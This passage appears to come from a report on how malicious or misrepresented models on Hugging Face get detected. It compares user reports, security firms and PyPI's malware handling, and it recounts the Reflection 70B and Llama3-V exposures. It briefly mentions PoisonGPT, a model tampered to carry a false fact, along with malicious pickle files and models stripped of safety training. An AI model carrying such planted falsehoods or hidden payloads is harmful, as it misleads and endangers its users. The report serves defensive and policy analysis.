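Hugging Face does not appear to publish how many reports it receives about malicious models, how many are correct, or how many come from ordinary users. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate the share of malicious uploads that users catch. Staff also have to spend time on harmless uploads that users wrongly report, such as the documented 44-byte demonstration file, just as they do on a scanner's false alarms.

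Removals are an unreliable substitute for the missing figures because Hugging Face does not remove everything that people notice. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the company had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. In July 2026 the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety training removed. Anyone could find these by tag, so whether they stay up depends on the hub's policy and how the hub applies it.

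Most such models are not malicious towards the people who download them, but an attacker can easily pass off a malicious model as one of them. According to Düzgün, both Mir2k models were presented as uncensored, and one of the anthfu repositories had "uncensored" in its name. People who download an uncensored model expect it to differ from the official release, so they may not be surprised when it behaves oddly.

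### Reflection 70B and Llama3-V

Volunteers have been much more successful at exposing models that were not what their developers claimed. The two best-known cases date from 2024, and neither involved malware.

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the software company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B on Hugging Face and called it the world's best open model. He said it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had learned to correct its own mistakes, and he published benchmark scores that rivalled those of the leading closed models.

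Within days, others had tried and failed to reproduce the scores. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, found that the uploaded weights did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Members of r/LocalLLaMA, the forum that charles25565 used, compared the weights with Meta's and concluded that the upload was based on the older Llama 3.

Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a version running on a private server. Some testers then reported signs that this version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude model. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this. In October, Chaudhary published a review acknowledging that an error in the testing code had inflated some of the original scores. Public tests had shown that the claims were wrong well before anyone explained why.

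In late May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model for images and text that they said they had trained for less than $500. A user noticed that its code and structure were almost the same as those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The user raised this on the Llama3-V project's page but found that the comments had disappeared, so they posted the evidence on MiniCPM's GitHub page.

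The MiniCPM team then supplied further evidence. Llama3-V could read characters from ancient Chinese bamboo strips, an ability that came from images the team had collected and labelled but never published. It also made mistakes similar to MiniCPM's when reading these characters. In early June two of the developers apologised and withdrew the model.

An ordinary user started this investigation, but the developers of the copied model had the best test, because nobody else could have known that the bamboo characters were in their private training data. Malware detection would also benefit from having members of the public report suspicions and experts confirm them, provided that the public knows whom to tell.

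### Why hidden malware is harder to expose

Reflection 70B's developers made a precise public claim that anyone with enough computing power could test by running the same benchmarks. Malicious uploads usually come with no claim worth testing. If a model is described only as "a small test version of Qwen2", a poor answer, or even no answer, would not seem suspicious.

Both 2024 models also had a known original, so investigators could subtract one model's weights from the other's or compare two programs line by line. Many converted or retrained models on a hub have no known original.

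Many people tested Reflection 70B because it was supposed to be the best model available. They shared their results publicly, so they could build on each other's findings. By contrast, a malicious model with 100 downloads may never have two users who talk to each other, even if faked likes make it look popular.

Users in the 2024 cases could also test safely and repeat each other's results. A disappointing benchmark score does no harm to the person who runs the benchmark, and the next person will get much the same score. But the first person to load a malicious pickle file may have their passwords stolen without seeing anything unusual. Someone who repeats the test on another operating system may find no problem, as Linux users would have with the Privacy Filter script.

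Reflection 70B disappointed people on almost every test they tried. PoisonGPT was more like hidden malware, because its single false fact gave users no reason to compare it with the original model. Users are likely to expose a tampered model only if the tampering causes a visible failure or somebody already has a reason to check.

### What happens at a software package registry

The Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes most of the libraries that Python programmers install, has faced malicious uploads for longer than model hubs have. It is a useful comparison because anyone can publish there and its files also run code on the user's computer. Most packages are plain Python, so they should be easier for users to inspect than models.

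Even so, specialists appear to find most malicious uploads. Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed PyPI's administrators for *Bad Snakes* (2023) and found that outside security researchers had taken on scanning the registry, sorting the results and reporting the malicious packages. The administrators would not accept a scanner that flagged even one harmless package in 1,000. They had too few staff to handle false alarms, which the researchers filtered out before reporting.

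PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and handled about two-thirds of them within four hours, according to its review of the year. The review doesn't separate reports by professionals from those by ordinary users, so it can't provide a percentage to compare with Hugging Face. It does show that a registry can publish the number of reports and its response times without revealing who sent them.

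PyPI can also quarantine a reported package, which stops people from installing it while an administrator investigates. If a model hub did the same, a user who correctly reported a malicious model after 2,000 downloads would protect everyone who would otherwise have downloaded it during the investigation. Attackers could also use false reports to block harmless models, so the hub might reserve immediate quarantine for reports from users whose past reports were accurate.

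Users sometimes catch malware on PyPI, including in one case involving AI software. In December 2024 an attacker inserted a cryptocurrency miner into the package for Ultralytics, the library that runs the YOLO image models. Nguyen and colleagues mention that the attacker altered the parts of the library that download and load models. A user reported on the project's GitHub page that the published package did not match the source code there.

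Like the people who exposed Llama3-V, that user had an original to compare with. The miner also used a lot of computing power, which people notice, and a great many developers had the library. An infostealer that runs for a few seconds on the machines of an obscure model's few users would offer none of these clues. The PyPI experience supports the view that users are a useful second check on popular software, and that specialists find most of the rest.

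### Who appears in the record

Independent researchers, like security firms, often have something to promote when they publish a finding, even if they sell nothing. Düzgün's article, for instance, introduces a free program for detecting and cleaning altered GGUF files. An ordinary user who reports a model and moves on has no such reason to publish.

News coverage then increases the difference. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the fake Privacy Filter relied on HiddenLayer's blog post and credited the firm with the discovery. Other outlets covered the same post. A reader who searched for the case would find many articles naming HiddenLayer, but they would all depend on that one source, so they would not be independent evidence that the firm was first. The Reddit user is mentioned mainly in minor summaries.

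Published cases could greatly understate the share of malicious models that users report. As a hypothetical example, suppose Hugging Face removes 100 malicious models in a year, 60 after reports from users and 40 after reports from firms. The firms write articles about 20 of theirs, but only two of the user reports are made public. Someone who relied on published cases would count 22 discoveries and credit users with 9% of them, although users reported 60% of the removed models.

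But the same 22 cases would also appear if users had made only two correct reports all year. The record favours firms, which is a reason to distrust the 9% but not to assume that the true figure is much higher. Uploads that stayed online for a long time provide some evidence. The two nullifAI models stayed up for more than eight months, and if any users reported them, the reports had no effect.

Firms' discoveries may also be missing from the public record. A company that finds a malicious model while working for a customer may have to keep it confidential, and Hugging Face may not announce when it deletes uploads that its own scanners or staff caught. Unannounced removals would make the hub look less effective at catching malicious models than it is.

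Hugging Face could correct much of this by publishing a short entry for each malicious model it removes. The entry would need the upload and removal dates, the labels scanners had given the model before the first report, and whether that report came from a user, a firm, a researcher or the hub's own staff. It could leave out names and any details that would help an attacker. Keeping the entry separate from the repository would preserve the user's report after the model was removed.
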